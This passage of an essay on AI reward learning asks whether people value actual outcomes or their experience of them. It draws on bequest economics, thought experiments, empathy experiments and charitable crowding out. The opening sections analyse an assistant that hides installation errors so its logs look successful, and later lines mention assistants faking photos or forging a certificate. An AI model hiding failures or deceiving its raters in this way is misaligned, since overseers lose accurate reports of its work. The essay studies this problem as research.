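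The ambiguity in the CUDA example has two parts. First, as Lang and colleagues describe, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so the system can't learn separate values for those two cases. Second, a short calculation reveals a trade-off between the value of stopping early and the value of a hidden failure, and G_obs lies in this part of the ambiguity. The published results don't show which of the many compatible returns the system learned in the failed test. Hiding errors is the wrong policy there because the researchers gave their simulated rater an outcome-based reward, but it would have been the right policy for a rater who wanted good-looking logs.

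Lang and colleagues mention some possible remedies. Raters could inspect a few runs completely, though this takes more work. Inspection would help a system that already assumes an outcome-based reward, but it wouldn't reveal which kind of reward the rater has. A rater who inspects a failed installation knows it failed, and she scores it at −10 whether she cares about the computer or about what she sees. She never gets to score a failure she doesn't know about. Raters could also question the assistant about what the log leaves out, but this helps only if the assistant reports what it knows and not what a human would believe.

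### Why choices made beforehand are better evidence

Someone who rates a log has already had the experience she is rating. She can't foresee a mismatch between that experience and the facts, because whatever she suspects about the facts is already part of how the log looks to her. If she begins to suspect that silent logs hide failures, she will score them lower, and by the same amount whether she wants outcomes or experiences.

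A choice made beforehand can be different. Suppose she is setting up the assistant with the silent log and can choose between two settings. The careful setting installs the software 90% of the time and shows an error when it fails. The quick setting succeeds 50% of the time and hides every failure. She won't read the logs for several months, and by then she'll have forgotten which setting she chose and will again take silence to mean a 90% chance of success.

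If she wants working software, the careful setting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 and the quick one is worth 0. If she wants logs that look good to her, the careful setting is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−10) = 6.2, while the quick one always gives her a silent log, worth 8. With β = 1, she picks the careful setting more than 99.9% of the time in the first case and about 14% of the time in the second. A few choices like this would show which of the two she wants. Her ratings months later would not, since she would rate a silent log 8 and an error −10 in both cases.

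The example works only if she forgets which setting she chose. Lang and colleagues prove that if a rater knows exactly how the assistant behaves and reasons perfectly from what she sees, then the average of G_obs equals the average of G for every policy. If she remembered choosing the quick setting, she would take silence to mean a 50% chance of success and score it at 0, and if she remembered choosing the careful one, she would know that silence means success. The quick setting would then average 0 and the careful one 8 for both kinds of rater, so her choice wouldn't show which kind she is. A choice made beforehand therefore distinguishes the two kinds only if she expects to be misled later, and a rating can't distinguish them at all.

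### Judging by estimates, caring about facts

Choices made beforehand have a practical drawback, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses in his essay *The Pointers Problem*. He imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of those worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks those worlds as highly as the others. If a picture does show mass graves, probably in a news broadcast, the person ranks that world low. The system may then learn that people want to keep genocides out of the news.

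An obvious fix is to have the person rank descriptions of the actions the system could take instead. Wentworth thinks this would work for a perfect reasoner with an accurate picture of the world, but gives three reasons it may fail for real people. They can't think through all the effects of an action. Their picture of the world may be wrong. And some actions may not fit into that picture, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a premodern thinker's. The rater choosing between two settings has an advantage, because someone has told her how often each one fails and what it will hide.

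Wentworth mainly claims that people value the actual state of the world, although their behavior depends only on their estimates of it. Some people's happiness will never depend on anything we choose, so our choices can't show how much we value it, yet Wentworth still values it. This is a clear statement of the outcome hypothesis, and many readers will find that it describes them. But the evidence for it is introspection, and if Wentworth is right about behavior, behavior couldn't have provided that evidence.

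The essay also raises a difficulty for outcome-based rewards. Someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, not just to seem happy. If there are no ghosts, no state of the world corresponds to what this person wants, and it's unclear what a helpful system should do. An experience-based reward avoids this problem because people can have beliefs about ghosts even if ghosts don't exist. This makes the reward easier to define, but it isn't a reason to think that anyone has one.

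### Modeling what raters believe

The matrix B is unrealistic for most tasks, because no rater assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace it with something closer to how people think. They describe each run by a list of features, such as "the hand is grasping the ball", each with a strength. The true return is the sum of each feature's actual strength times the value the rater places on that feature. Her feedback is the same sum, but with the strengths she believes are there. This model also covers a rater who sees everything but can't judge it, like someone who has read a long proof and can't tell whether it's correct.

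In an early experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand and a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters believed it was grasping the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behavior. A system that accurately modeled the raters' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping, and then train the robot to actually grasp the ball.

Lang and Forré also show that such a system can recover the whole return function if the actual features of every run can be built by adding and subtracting the beliefs that raters form about what they see. For example, if a rater gives 10 to a video in which she believes the hand grasped the ball, and 4 to one in which she believes it grasped the ball and then dropped it, the system can infer that dropping the ball is worth −6 to her. The earlier matrix model is a special case. Nobody has a complete list of a person's features,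 but Lang and Forré show that a less exact model can be enough if it can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the exact one allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but this proposal is preliminary and they haven't tested it.

All of this would help the system infer what a rater thought she was approving. But it assumes that her values apply to the actual features. Her feedback would be exactly the same if they applied to the features she believes are there. The system can learn that she gives 10 to a grasped ball, but not whether the ball has to be in the hand or she only has to believe it is.

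## Wills and life insurance: results the chooser never sees

The rater's choice of settings was informative only because she would forget making it. Choices that separate wanting outcomes from wanting experiences don't always require a forgetful rater or a secretive care home, because people constantly make choices whose results they know they'll never see. They write wills, buy life insurance that can't pay out while they're alive, keep promises to friends who have died, and give to charities that will never tell them who got the money. These choices seem to give a learning system all the evidence it could need that people want outcomes.

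The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a parent who takes steps to make his young children a little more likely to prosper long after his death. He won't be alive to enjoy their prosperity, so he can't be after the feeling of seeing them do well as adults. The entry uses the example to argue against the view that every desire, like hunger, aims at a feeling in the person who has it.

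The objection is partly correct. Someone who cared only about what she would later see and feel would have no preference between a will that leaves everything to her daughter and one that leaves it to a stranger, provided that neither of them reads it before she dies. But people don't choose their heirs at random. Still, it's harder than it looks to show how much people give up for results they won't see, and harder still to show that they do it for the results.

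### How much of an estate is deliberate

A woman who dies with $200,000 in the bank may have wanted to leave it to her children, or she may have been saving it for a nursing home she never needed. Her bank balance fits both motives, because the same savings would pay for care if she needed it and go to her heirs if she didn't. Lockwood (2010) calls this a "fundamental identification problem" in *The Importance of Bequest Motives*.

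In *To Leave or Not to Leave*, Kopczuk and Lupton (2007) tried to distinguish elderly single people who want to leave money from those who don't by looking at how much they spend. They used a life-cycle model, which calculates how someone would spread her money over the years she might have left, and allowed each group a different spending pattern. The data don't record who belongs to which group, so they had to estimate the size of the groups and their spending patterns together.

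Roughly three-fourths of these people had a bequest motive, meaning a wish to leave money behind, and on average they spent about 25% less than they would have without one. Kopczuk and Lupton also estimate that heirs will receive about four-fifths of the whole sample's net wealth, and that the bequest motive accounts for about half of that.

The accuracy of an estimate like this depends on what the model assumes about how a person with no heirs in mind would spend. If she fears medical bills more than the model assumes, her extra caution will look like generosity. *Annuitized Wealth and Post-Retirement Saving* (Laitner, Silverman and Stolyarov, 2014) models households that save because they face health risks they can't insure against. The model offers an explanation for why the average wealth of a generation of retirees rises, why few of them buy annuities (contracts that turn a lump sum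 into an income for life), and why bequests are relatively scarce.

Few retirees buy long-term care insurance, which pays for a nursing home. Many economists took this as evidence against bequest motives, since anyone who goes without it risks her children's inheritance. Lockwood (2014), in *Incidental Bequests*, argues that it is evidence for them, especially when people are also slow to spend their savings.

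Suppose a retired woman has $200,000 more than she needs for ordinary living, and a one in four chance of needing care that would cost all of it. She can insure against this for $70,000, which is $20,000 more than the expected cost of the care. If she has no interest in leaving money to anyone, the policy is attractive because it frees $130,000 for her to spend. Without it, she has to keep the full $200,000 in reserve, which she will probably never need.

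If she wants her children to have money, the reserve isn't wasted when she stays healthy, because they inherit it. Without the insurance, they have a three in four chance of inheriting $200,000, which averages out to $150,000. With it, they inherit $130,000 for certain. She may well take the risk and go without it. Caution alone would also explain a large reserve, but a cautious person should want the insurance too. Someone who keeps the reserve and turns down the insurance seems more likely to have heirs in mind.

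Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, compared models with retirees' actual saving and insurance choices. Models in which people care only about their own consumption fit those choices badly. Models in which bequests are a luxury good, something that takes a larger share of people's money as they get richer, fit well. Saving and insurance choices together are better evidence of a wish to leave money than savings alone, though people also go without insurance because they distrust insurers or never get around to buying it. If a model leaves out such reasons, their effects may be counted as a wish to leave money.

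Term life insurance, which pays only if the buyer dies within a set number of years, is clearer evidence because the payout can't be money left over from saving for a nursing home, and the buyer can never spend it. People who are married or have children buy more of it, and so do people who say they care a lot about leaving money. So at least some people knowingly pay for something that will happen only after they die.

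The economic evidence adds little to this. Many models of bequests attach a value to the amount a person leaves, an approach economists call "warm glow". The formula is the same whether the person values her children having the money or enjoys thinking about them having it while she's alive.

### The comfort of having signed

The present-comfort explanation is based on the second possibility. A father who buys life insurance sleeps better from that night on, and he may be buying it for that reason. His being dead when the money arrives doesn't rule this out, because he gets the comfort while he is alive.

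Suppose he is choosing between two insurers that charge the same premium. He thinks the first would pay his daughter's claim with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.9. If he wants her to be financially secure and values that at 10, the policies are worth 9.9 and 9.0 to him. With β = 1, he picks the first insurer with probability σ(0.9) = 0.711. If he instead wants comfort, and his comfort is 10 times the probability he assigns to her being secure, the policies are worth the same amounts to him and he picks the first insurer with the same probability.

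The same thing happens with any will, policy or promise. Write the expected outcome-based reward of option a, calculated from his beliefs when he chooses, as

V_out(a) = Σ P(s | a) · R_out(s)

and suppose that his comfort is C(a) = f(V_out(a)), where f is any increasing function. An option with a higher V_out always gives more comfort, so outcomes and comfort rank the options identically. If f just multiplies by a constant, the choice probabilities match too, once β is adjusted. The comfort is then the same average that Kaelbling and colleagues used for their robot, except that the father may want the belief for its own sake.

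(If f isn't a straight line, comfort might leave a trace. Going from 99% to 100% might soothe him much more than going from 50% to 51%, and he'd then pay more for the last percentage point than the outcome alone could justify. But people overpay for certainty in gambles over cash as well, so this wouldn't be good evidence that he is buying comfort.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parent who can only hope that his efforts will help his children. It argues that he therefore gets little satisfaction now, so satisfaction can't be his goal. This fails as an argument from his choices. Suppose he raises his children's chance of prospering from 0.50 to 0.52, and their prosperity is worth 10. The expected outcome improves by 0.2, and so does his comfort. The gain is therefore small whether he wants the outcome or the comfort. The argument also needs the claim that his comfort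 feels too weak to explain what he gives up, and he can know that only by introspection.

A woman's generosity in a will she changes on her deathbed doesn't show whether she wants her heirs to benefit or wants the comfort of expecting that they will. Comfort is worth less when she has only hours to enjoy it, so if she were after comfort, she should be willing to give up less money for it than she was at 50. But she also has less use for her money than she did at 50, so she might be generous even if she wanted only the comfort.

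The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. His act is harder to explain this way, because he gives up his life for perhaps a second of comfort. A defender of egoism can say that he was avoiding years of guilt. The entry replies that such guilt may presuppose a desire that isn't about himself. This is an old reply, and it also applies to the father's comfort.

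### Comfort without the outcome

No will can refute the explanation that people write wills for the comfort it gives them now, as long as that comfort rises with how likely they think the outcome is. An option that gives the comfort without the outcome could refute it, and philosophers have invented one. A parent must choose between a child who thrives while the parent believes the child is dead, and a child who is dead while the parent believes the child is thriving.

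An early version appears in a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, *Desire Fulfillment* (2004), which credits it to Alonzo Fyfe and has a whole family in place of the child. A mad scientist kidnaps you and your family. He offers to let your family live in pleasant but secluded captivity, while making you believe that he tortured and killed them. Or he will torture and kill them, while making you believe that they are living in pleasant captivity. Either way, he will erase your memory of the bargain. If a living family is worth 10 and a dead one 0, the options look like this:

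| What the chooser wants | Family lives, chooser believes they are dead | Family dies, chooser believes they are alive |
|---|---|---|
| The family to be alive | 10 | 0 |
| To believe afterward that they are alive | 0 | 10 |
| To feel comfort while choosing | 10 | 0 |

Chappell reports that most people pick the first option. This isn't a survey result, and people give up nothing by saying they would save their family from an imaginary scientist. Still, it would be surprising if a proper survey found the opposite.

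Chappell uses the case to argue that if well-being depends on people's desires actually being fulfilled, then falsely believing they are fulfilled isn't enough. One commenter objects that a man who says "I don't care what you do to me, just don't harm my family" isn't thinking about his own well-being. That may be a problem for the theory of well-being, but the case is still evidence about what he wants.

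Another reader objects that people can't believe the scientist will erase their memory, so they choose whatever would hurt least if they remembered. This is a good objection, because a choice separates the two kinds of reward only if the chooser foresees that what he will believe won't match what is true. Suppose he thinks the procedure will fail with probability q, in which case he'll know the truth. If he wants only to believe that his family is alive, saving them is worth 10q and the pleasant delusion is worth 10(1 − q). He would save them only if he thought the procedure more likely to fail than to work.

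He probably needs less doubt than that, because the stakes probably aren't equal. Knowing that he had his family tortured to death would be far worse than wrongly believing that somebody else had cruelly killed them. If that knowledge is worth −90 and q is the chance that the hypnosis fails, choosing the delusion is worth −90q + 10(1 − q), and he'd save his family whenever q was above 1/11, or about 9%. Plenty of people would think a mad scientist's hypnosis was at least that likely to fail.

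Chappell answers that everybody knows what forgetting is like, and offers a case that needs no hypnosis. A passionate artist might believe that nobody will appreciate her work, when she'll be famous after her death. Or she might believe that fame is coming, when it isn't. Many people say they'd prefer the first life. The artist never finds out the truth in either life, so the worry about failed procedures doesn't apply. But the people who say this are comparing two descriptions rather than making a choice, and they know as they compare them which artist ends up famous.

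The same problem affects the original case, as the last row of the table shows. The parent knows whether he has saved or condemned his family until he loses his memory. Choosing to save them counts against the hypothesis that he wants to believe later that they are alive, but a reward based on comfort felt while choosing predicts the same choice as a reward based on outcomes.

The comfort explanation works only if the father largely ignores how he'll feel for the rest of his life. If he spends a minute in relief and then 30 years in grief, that minute has to outweigh nearly 16 million others. Anyone who adds up experiences over time, as reward learning normally does, would choose the delusion. People can be very shortsighted, but the same father buys a pension, which suggests he does care about his later years.

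A better version of the case would vary the delay between the choice and the false belief, from an hour for some people to a second for others. Someone who wants comfort would get an hour of relief from saving his family with the long delay and almost none with the short one, so he should increasingly prefer the delusion as the delay shrinks. The delay would make no difference to someone who wants his family alive. A defender of the comfort explanation could still say that the comfort lies in the act of deciding and takes no time. But then "comfort" is just a name for whatever makes an option attractive, and the explanation no longer makes distinct predictions.

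The skeptical reader proposes a different test, with a lever. In one position, the scientist has rewired your brain so that you feel bliss while you watch your family being tortured. In the other, your family is having a wonderful time while you feel only terror and despair. The reader expects people to end up choosing bliss. As Chappell points out, this wouldn't show that they don't care about their families, because the difference in feeling is so extreme that it could outweigh everything else. With a mixed reward, if the family's fate is worth 10 and the difference between bliss and despair is worth 100, a person would pick bliss unless w, the weight on the family's actual fate, were above 0.91. A learning system would therefore learn much only if the person chose despair.

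Nobody will run any of these experiments. Social psychologists have tried much gentler ones, which offer people comfort by some route other than helping.

### Butler's stone

The old reply to the comfort explanation is that the father's policy comforts him because he already wants his daughter to be secure. A policy for a stranger's daughter would comfort him much less. If he has to care about his daughter before the policy can comfort him, the argument goes, comfort can't be all he cares about.

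Joseph Butler, an English bishop, argued this way in a sermon in the 1720s. He thought that if we had no more appetite for food than for a stone, eating food would give us no more pleasure than swallowing the stone. Stewart (1992) recounts in *Butler's Argument Against Psychological Hedonism* that philosophers widely regarded this as the classic refutation of the view that people want only pleasure. David Hume reused the argument without crediting Butler. More recent commentators find the argument less convincing.

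Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, reconstructs Butler's argument from the premise that some things give us a pleasure they could give only by fulfilling a desire we already had for them. Butler concludes that we sometimes desire those things themselves, apart from the pleasure.

The philosopher Elliott Sober (1992) makes the standard objection that Butler's premise is about what people want, while hedonism is about why they want it. The pleasure does come after the desire, but the expectation of pleasure can come before it. For example, someone at a football match between two teams he has never heard of might pick the team in green because he knows he'll enjoy the afternoon more if he supports a side. By halftime he really does want green to win, and he's delighted when they score. His delight depends on his wanting them to win, as Butler says, but he adopted that desire for the sake of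 the delight.

A father could be like the football spectator. He might come to want his daughter's security because he expects comfort, and get that comfort when he signs. This is an odd picture of a father, but Butler's premise doesn't rule it out.

Lord Kames, a Scottish judge, tried to close this gap in 1751. He argued that nobody can expect gratification from a good deed until he wants to do it, because without the desire the deed wouldn't gratify him. Tilley shows that this doesn't follow. A trusted friend might tell the father, "I slept well after buying life insurance," and the father could expect the same before he wants a policy. Tilley then limits the argument to expectations that rest on strong evidence, and it still fails. If many similar things have pleased someone in the past, he can have strong evidence that a new one will please him before he wants it.

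Some readers think Butler was arguing against a cruder view, that every desire is a desire for pleasure. On this view, "he wants his daughter to be secure" is a loose way of saying that he wants the pleasure he connects with her security. Butler's argument is slightly stronger against this view, since most people will find the ordinary reading of his premise more plausible. But someone who holds the view will take the premise to mean that the pleasure comes from fulfilling an earlier desire for pleasure. Read that way, the premise doesn't show that anyone wants anything besides pleasure, and Butler can't insist on the ordinary reading without assuming the point in dispute.

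Tilley thinks the argument is still useful against the inference that, because people tend to feel good when they get what they want, they probably wanted the good feeling all along. If Butler's premise is true, the desire already explains the good feeling, so there's no need to suppose that the feeling was the aim. The fact that the father sleeps better after signing isn't evidence that he signed in order to sleep, since a father who wanted only his daughter's security would sleep better too.

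Butler's argument also applies to the formula for comfort, C(a) = f(V_out(a)), because the formula depends on R_out. Unless the father scores states of the world in some way, nothing determines which policies will comfort him. The present-comfort explanation therefore requires an outcome-based scoring, and a learning system that recovers this scoring from his choices has learned something real about him. It has not learned whether the scoring guides his choices directly or only through the comfort it produces.

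Like the assistant that could fake the dog owner's photos, an assistant that could forge an insurance certificate would need to know whether its user wants the outcome or the experience. Asking the father whether he'd like a forgery wouldn't settle this. He would say no either way, because the thought of leaving his daughter with nothing would immediately upset him.

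## Laboratory tests of why people help and give

If people help others in order to feel better, they should help less when there is an easier way to feel better. In the 1980s, the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and others built more than 20 experiments on this idea. Batson and Shaw (1991) illustrate it in *Evidence for Altruism* with two coworkers, Suzie and Frank. Suzie is suddenly attentive to Frank, who has money, and he can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father mails her two tickets, so she no longer needs Frank to go to the concert. If she walks past him to invite John, Frank can conclude that she wanted the concert.

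Batson asks whether anyone ever wants another person's welfare for its own sake, which he calls altruism, or whether people ultimately want only their own welfare, which he calls egoism. This is not quite the same as asking whether people want outcomes or experiences. Some egoistic motives aim at outcomes, such as getting paid. And Batson and Shaw define a goal as a change that someone wants in "his or her experienced world", which a convincing fake might provide. The experiments are still useful here because several of them remove an experience that a helper might be after and then check whether people keep helping.

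The tests start from the observation that people who feel empathy for someone in need tend to help more. Batson uses "empathy" to mean feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender toward the other person. He distinguishes it from personal distress, which is feeling upset or alarmed oneself.

### Watching Elaine

*Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (Batson, Duncan and colleagues, 1981) reports the best-known experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. Each of 44 female students watched what she thought was closed-circuit television of another student, Elaine, but was really a recording of an actress. Elaine appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while performing a task, and she clearly found them unpleasant. After the second trial, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually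 sensitive to shocks. The assistant wondered aloud whether the observer might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter then asked the observer if she would.

The researchers gave each participant a questionnaire on values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled out. Her answers were either very like the participant's own, to raise empathy, or very unlike them, to lower it. The researchers also varied how easy it was to escape, by telling some participants that if they said no they would have to watch eight more trials, and telling others that if they said no they could leave.

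A participant who only wants to stop seeing Elaine suffer can take the shocks or leave, and leaving is cheaper. One who wants Elaine's suffering to end gets nothing from leaving. These are the percentages who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Has to keep watching if she says no | Can leave if she says no |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy (Elaine seems different from her) | 64% | 18% |
| High empathy (Elaine seems similar to her) | 82% | 91% |

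Being able to leave made a big difference to whether women with low empathy helped, so many of them probably wanted relief from watching. It made no visible difference among women with high empathy, as we'd expect if they wanted to spare Elaine.

Each percentage is based on only 11 women, so the argument depends on replications. Batson's group found the same pattern in several more experiments, with different people in need and different ways of making escape easy. But in one study they told participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even people with high empathy helped less when they could leave. Batson's group had expected this, reasoning that a wish to spare Elaine can be real and still be weaker than a wish to avoid severe pain.

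That's plausible, but the result also suggests that the mild shocks had masked a second motive. When nearly everyone agrees to help, an extra motive is hard to detect. Once the shocks hurt more, empathic people's choices did depend on whether they would have to keep watching, so relief from watching seems to have mattered to them too.

A critic can also point out that participants might keep thinking about Elaine after leaving the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who walked out on her own mother in distress would expect to go on thinking about it. If empathic participants expected to stay upset about Elaine after leaving, they would help for their own relief whether or not they could leave.

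Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) tested this in *Altruism or psychological escape* by varying how easily participants expected to stop thinking about the person in need. Those with high empathy helped even when they expected to stop easily. *Premature Release of the Prime*, a chapter in a book about this research, reports that both of Stocks's experiments supported altruism. The design is a mild version of the mad scientist's offer to erase a parent's memory, because participants help even though they foresee that the other person's suffering won't bother them if they don't help and it continues.

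### Helping without hearing how it went

*Altruism Reconsidered* (Smith, Keating and Stotland, 1989) proposed that empathic people help in order to share the other person's joy when things improve, rather than for relief. A helper has to find out what happened to share that joy, so the researchers told some participants that they would hear how the person they helped was doing, and told others that they wouldn't.

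As with the night nurse at the care home, whether a participant will hear about the improvement should matter only if she wants to witness it.

The results depended on how the participants were grouped. Participants in the high-empathy condition helped more whether or not they expected to hear back, which favors the outcome hypothesis. But a check showed that the empathy manipulation hadn't worked properly, so Smith and colleagues set this comparison aside and regrouped the participants by how much more empathy than distress each had reported. Among those who wouldn't hear back, the more empathic group helped no more than the others, which favors the joy hypothesis. Batson and Shaw doubt that the regrouping was valid in this setting. They think the experiment somewhat favors altruism, but admit they have little confidence in it.

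Batson's group then ran three experiments of their own, reported in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (Batson et al., 1991). The first again varied whether helpers would learn the result of their help, and the pattern of helping fit altruism rather than empathic joy. This is probably the most direct evidence in this literature that people will help without expecting to see any benefit.

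In the other two experiments, participants couldn't help. They heard about a person in need and chose between hearing from her again and hearing from someone else. Before the choice, the researchers told them she had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of being much better by the time of the update. People looking for joy should want the update more when good news is more likely. Participants with high empathy wanted it more than those with low empathy, but their interest didn't rise steadily with the chance of good news.

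Batson and Shaw take this as support for altruism, and it does count against joy as the motive, but it isn't good evidence for a purely outcome-based reward. Hearing an update does nothing for the person in need, so people who cared only about her actual condition would have no reason to prefer it unless they thought they might be able to help later. People who choose an update that will probably be bad news seem to want to know the truth. Knowing is an experience, and an experience-based reward can favor unpleasant experiences.

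### The mood-fixing pill

In *Empathy-Based Helping: Is It Selflessly or Selfishly Motivated?*, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1987) suggested a different egoistic motive. They thought empathy for a suffering person makes people sad, and that sad people help because helping cheers them up. If so, anything else that cheered them up would satisfy that motive equally well.

One experiment tested whether people help in order to feel better. Researchers gave participants a placebo and told them it would fix their current mood for about half an hour. A sad person who believes this can't expect to feel better by helping. Empathic participants who thought their moods were fixed were no more helpful than people with low empathy, which favors the experience hypothesis.

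In *Empathic Concern and Helping Behavior*, Schroeder, Dovidio and colleagues (1988) also told people that a drug had made their moods unchangeable, but didn't find that this removed the effect of empathy. Batson and Shaw attribute part of the disagreement to distraction in Cialdini's experiments. Hearing about a drug's side effects just before being asked to help could well take someone's mind off the person in need.

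To avoid the distraction, both camps switched to promising some participants a pleasant experience whether they helped or not. In 1988, Schaller and Cialdini claimed support for the mood explanation, but called that support weak. According to Batson and Shaw, the effect on the amount of help offered was statistically reliable only in an analysis, chosen afterward, that accounted for the time of semester. Batson's group ran two similar studies in 1989 and found that empathic people helped just as much when they expected to be cheered up anyway. Batson and Shaw conclude that the mood explanation is probably wrong, though they acknowledge that they may be the ones who are wrong.

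In principle, the pill is a very good separating case, but it works only if the participant believes in it, and people may doubt it just as they doubt the mad scientist's hypnosis. It also holds only her feelings constant, so if she wants to believe that the other person is all right, she can still get that belief by helping.

### Why hedonism survives

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* notes that hedonism, the target of Butler's argument, covers avoiding pain as well as seeking pleasure. In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argue that Batson's experiments do not refute hedonism, because each experiment tests a particular pleasure or pain and a hedonist can always suggest another.

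People might help others to avoid feeling guilty, so Batson's group tried to remove that motive by giving them a good excuse for not helping. In one study, volunteers had to pass a qualifying test before they could take shocks for someone else. The researchers told some of them that most students failed it. A person who only wants a clear conscience can volunteer, make a halfhearted attempt and blame the test. Participants with low empathy did worse when they were told the test was hard, but those with high empathy did better. This makes guilt an unlikely explanation for why the empathic participants tried to help.

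The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another possible motive, fear of divine punishment, since an experimenter can promise privacy from other people but not from God. More seriously, none of these experiments can remove the comfort that a participant feels as she agrees to help, so the present-comfort explanation fits their results too. Even with the pill, a defender of this explanation can say that the participant wants the reassuring belief, or that she expects relief too brief to count as a change of mood.

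Sober and Wilson argue against hedonism on evolutionary grounds. Suppose that natural selection favors parents who protect their children. One kind of parent wants the child to be safe. Another wants only to avoid pain, but feels pain whenever she believes that the child is in danger. The two usually act the same way, but the hedonistic parent acts only if her belief causes enough pain. If it fails to do so 1 time in 20, her child goes unprotected those times. A parent who wants the child's safety directly doesn't have this problem, and a parent with both motives has a backup.

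The size of this advantage depends on how often the step fails, and evolution could have made failures very rare. The argument also applies better to parents than to students watching a stranger. But unlike the experiments, it can give a reason for favoring one motive even where both lead to the same choices.

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) raised another objection to Batson. They acknowledged his evidence against explanations based on escape, disapproval and guilt, but argued that people help when they feel oneness with the person in need. They measured this partly by asking participants to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. If the observer feels that Elaine is part of her, helping Elaine may not be altruism. This objection has less to do with outcomes and experiences, because the help could still aim at an outcome. Someone who thinks of Elaine as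 part of herself may want the shocks to actually stop.

### Larger and newer studies

The early experiments used few people, and psychologists have since found that many results from small studies don't hold up. But the basic link between empathy and helping looks fairly solid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2018 online study of 680 people by McAuliffe and colleagues, planned in advance, that clearly supported it.

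Producing empathy on demand is harder. In a 1986 experiment by Fultz and colleagues, participants read notes from Janet, a lonely student. The researchers told some participants to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective. They also led some to think that nobody would know if they refused to befriend her. The people who imagined her feelings offered more of their time, even in private. In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation* (2024), McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough repeated the experiment with 280 undergraduates. More empathic participants helped more, but neither the instructions nor the privacy significantly changed how much people helped. McCauley and colleagues call the replication partially successful.

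Other work also casts doubt on the instructions. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2018), in *Experimentally Induced Empathy does not Affect Monetarily Incentivized Dictator Game Behavior*, found that inducing empathy made no difference to how people split real money with someone else. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, combined the results of many experiments and found that asking people to stay objective lowered their empathy, but asking them to imagine the other person's feelings didn't significantly raise it compared with no instructions. So people in a typical "high empathy" group may just be reacting normally.

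This weakens the experiments that rely on such instructions. It matters less for whether people want outcomes or experiences, because the important comparison there is between people who can get an experience only by helping and people who can get it another way. The 2024 replication varied privacy, so it doesn't test whether empathic people still help when they can leave, when they won't hear the result, or when they think their moods are fixed.

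### Crowding out

A person can also get satisfaction from the act of helping, whatever the result. Batson's group tested for this in 1988. They told participants to expect a chance to spare someone electric shocks, then told half of them that they would not get that chance. Some also learned that, by luck, the person would no longer get any shocks. Empathic participants felt about as good when the person was spared by luck as when they had spared the person themselves.

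Economists call the satisfaction of giving itself "warm glow", and they look for it in what people do with money. James Andreoni set out the standard model in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). A donor's utility depends on three quantities:

U = U(x, G, g)

Here x is the money she keeps, G is the total the charity receives from everyone, and g is her own gift. A pure altruist cares about x and G, while someone who gives purely for warm glow cares about x and g. Andreoni calls a donor who cares about all three an impure altruist.

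Crowding out distinguishes donors who want the charity to have the money from donors who want the experience of giving. Suppose a donor has $46 and a charity already has $4. She is a pure altruist who wants the charity to end up with half of the combined $50, so she gives $21 and keeps $25. Now the government taxes her $6 and passes it to the charity, which leaves her with $40 and the charity with $10. The combined amount is still $50, so she wants the charity to have $25 and gives $15. Her gift has fallen by $6, the full amount of the tax. Economists call this complete crowding out.

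A donor who gives for warm glow, and likes to give away half of whatever she has, would cut her gift by only $3, from $23 to $20. She would do so because she is poorer, not because the charity is richer. Crowding out is then 50%.

(The tax matters. If someone else gave the charity another $6 and the donor kept her $46, even the pure altruist would give only $3 less, since the combined amount would have risen to $56.)

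Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993) found crowding out of 71.5%. This is less than pure altruism predicts, and economists have often read such results as a sign of warm glow. But the result can depend on how the experimenter describes the money. In *An Experimental Test of the Crowding Out Hypothesis* (2005), Eckel, Grossman and Johnston gave people different starting splits between themselves and a charity. Crowding out was close to zero when the researchers simply presented the split, but nearly complete when they described the charity's share as a tax on the participant's own money. A donor who looked only at the final amounts would have given the same in both cases.

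Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) also point out in *Why Do People Give?* that an impure altruist's crowding out depends on how much the charity already has. When it has little, another dollar does a lot of good, and the donor gives mainly out of concern for the total. As other people give more, each extra dollar does less good, but the donor enjoys giving it as much as before. An experiment that starts with a poorly funded charity can therefore miss warm glow altogether.

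Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues measured crowding out when a foundation's gift was small and when it was large. Each participant could buy books for a different child whose home had been damaged in a fire. The foundation gave a fixed amount for the child, and only the participant could add to it. When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 and the participant's own money fell from $46 to $40, crowding out was 97%. When the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34, with the same change in the participant's money, crowding out was 82%. A drop is expected under impure altruism, but both figures are high, and the researchers conclude that warm glow was weak and that concern for the child's total explained most of the giving.

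A small calculation shows how weak it could be. Take a donor who maximizes

0.40 ln x + 0.58 ln G + 0.02 ln g

With the same amounts of money, a donor who cares 29 times as much about the total as about her own gift would show crowding out of about 98% at the low level and 89% at the high level, roughly like the average participant.

### A gift that changes nothing

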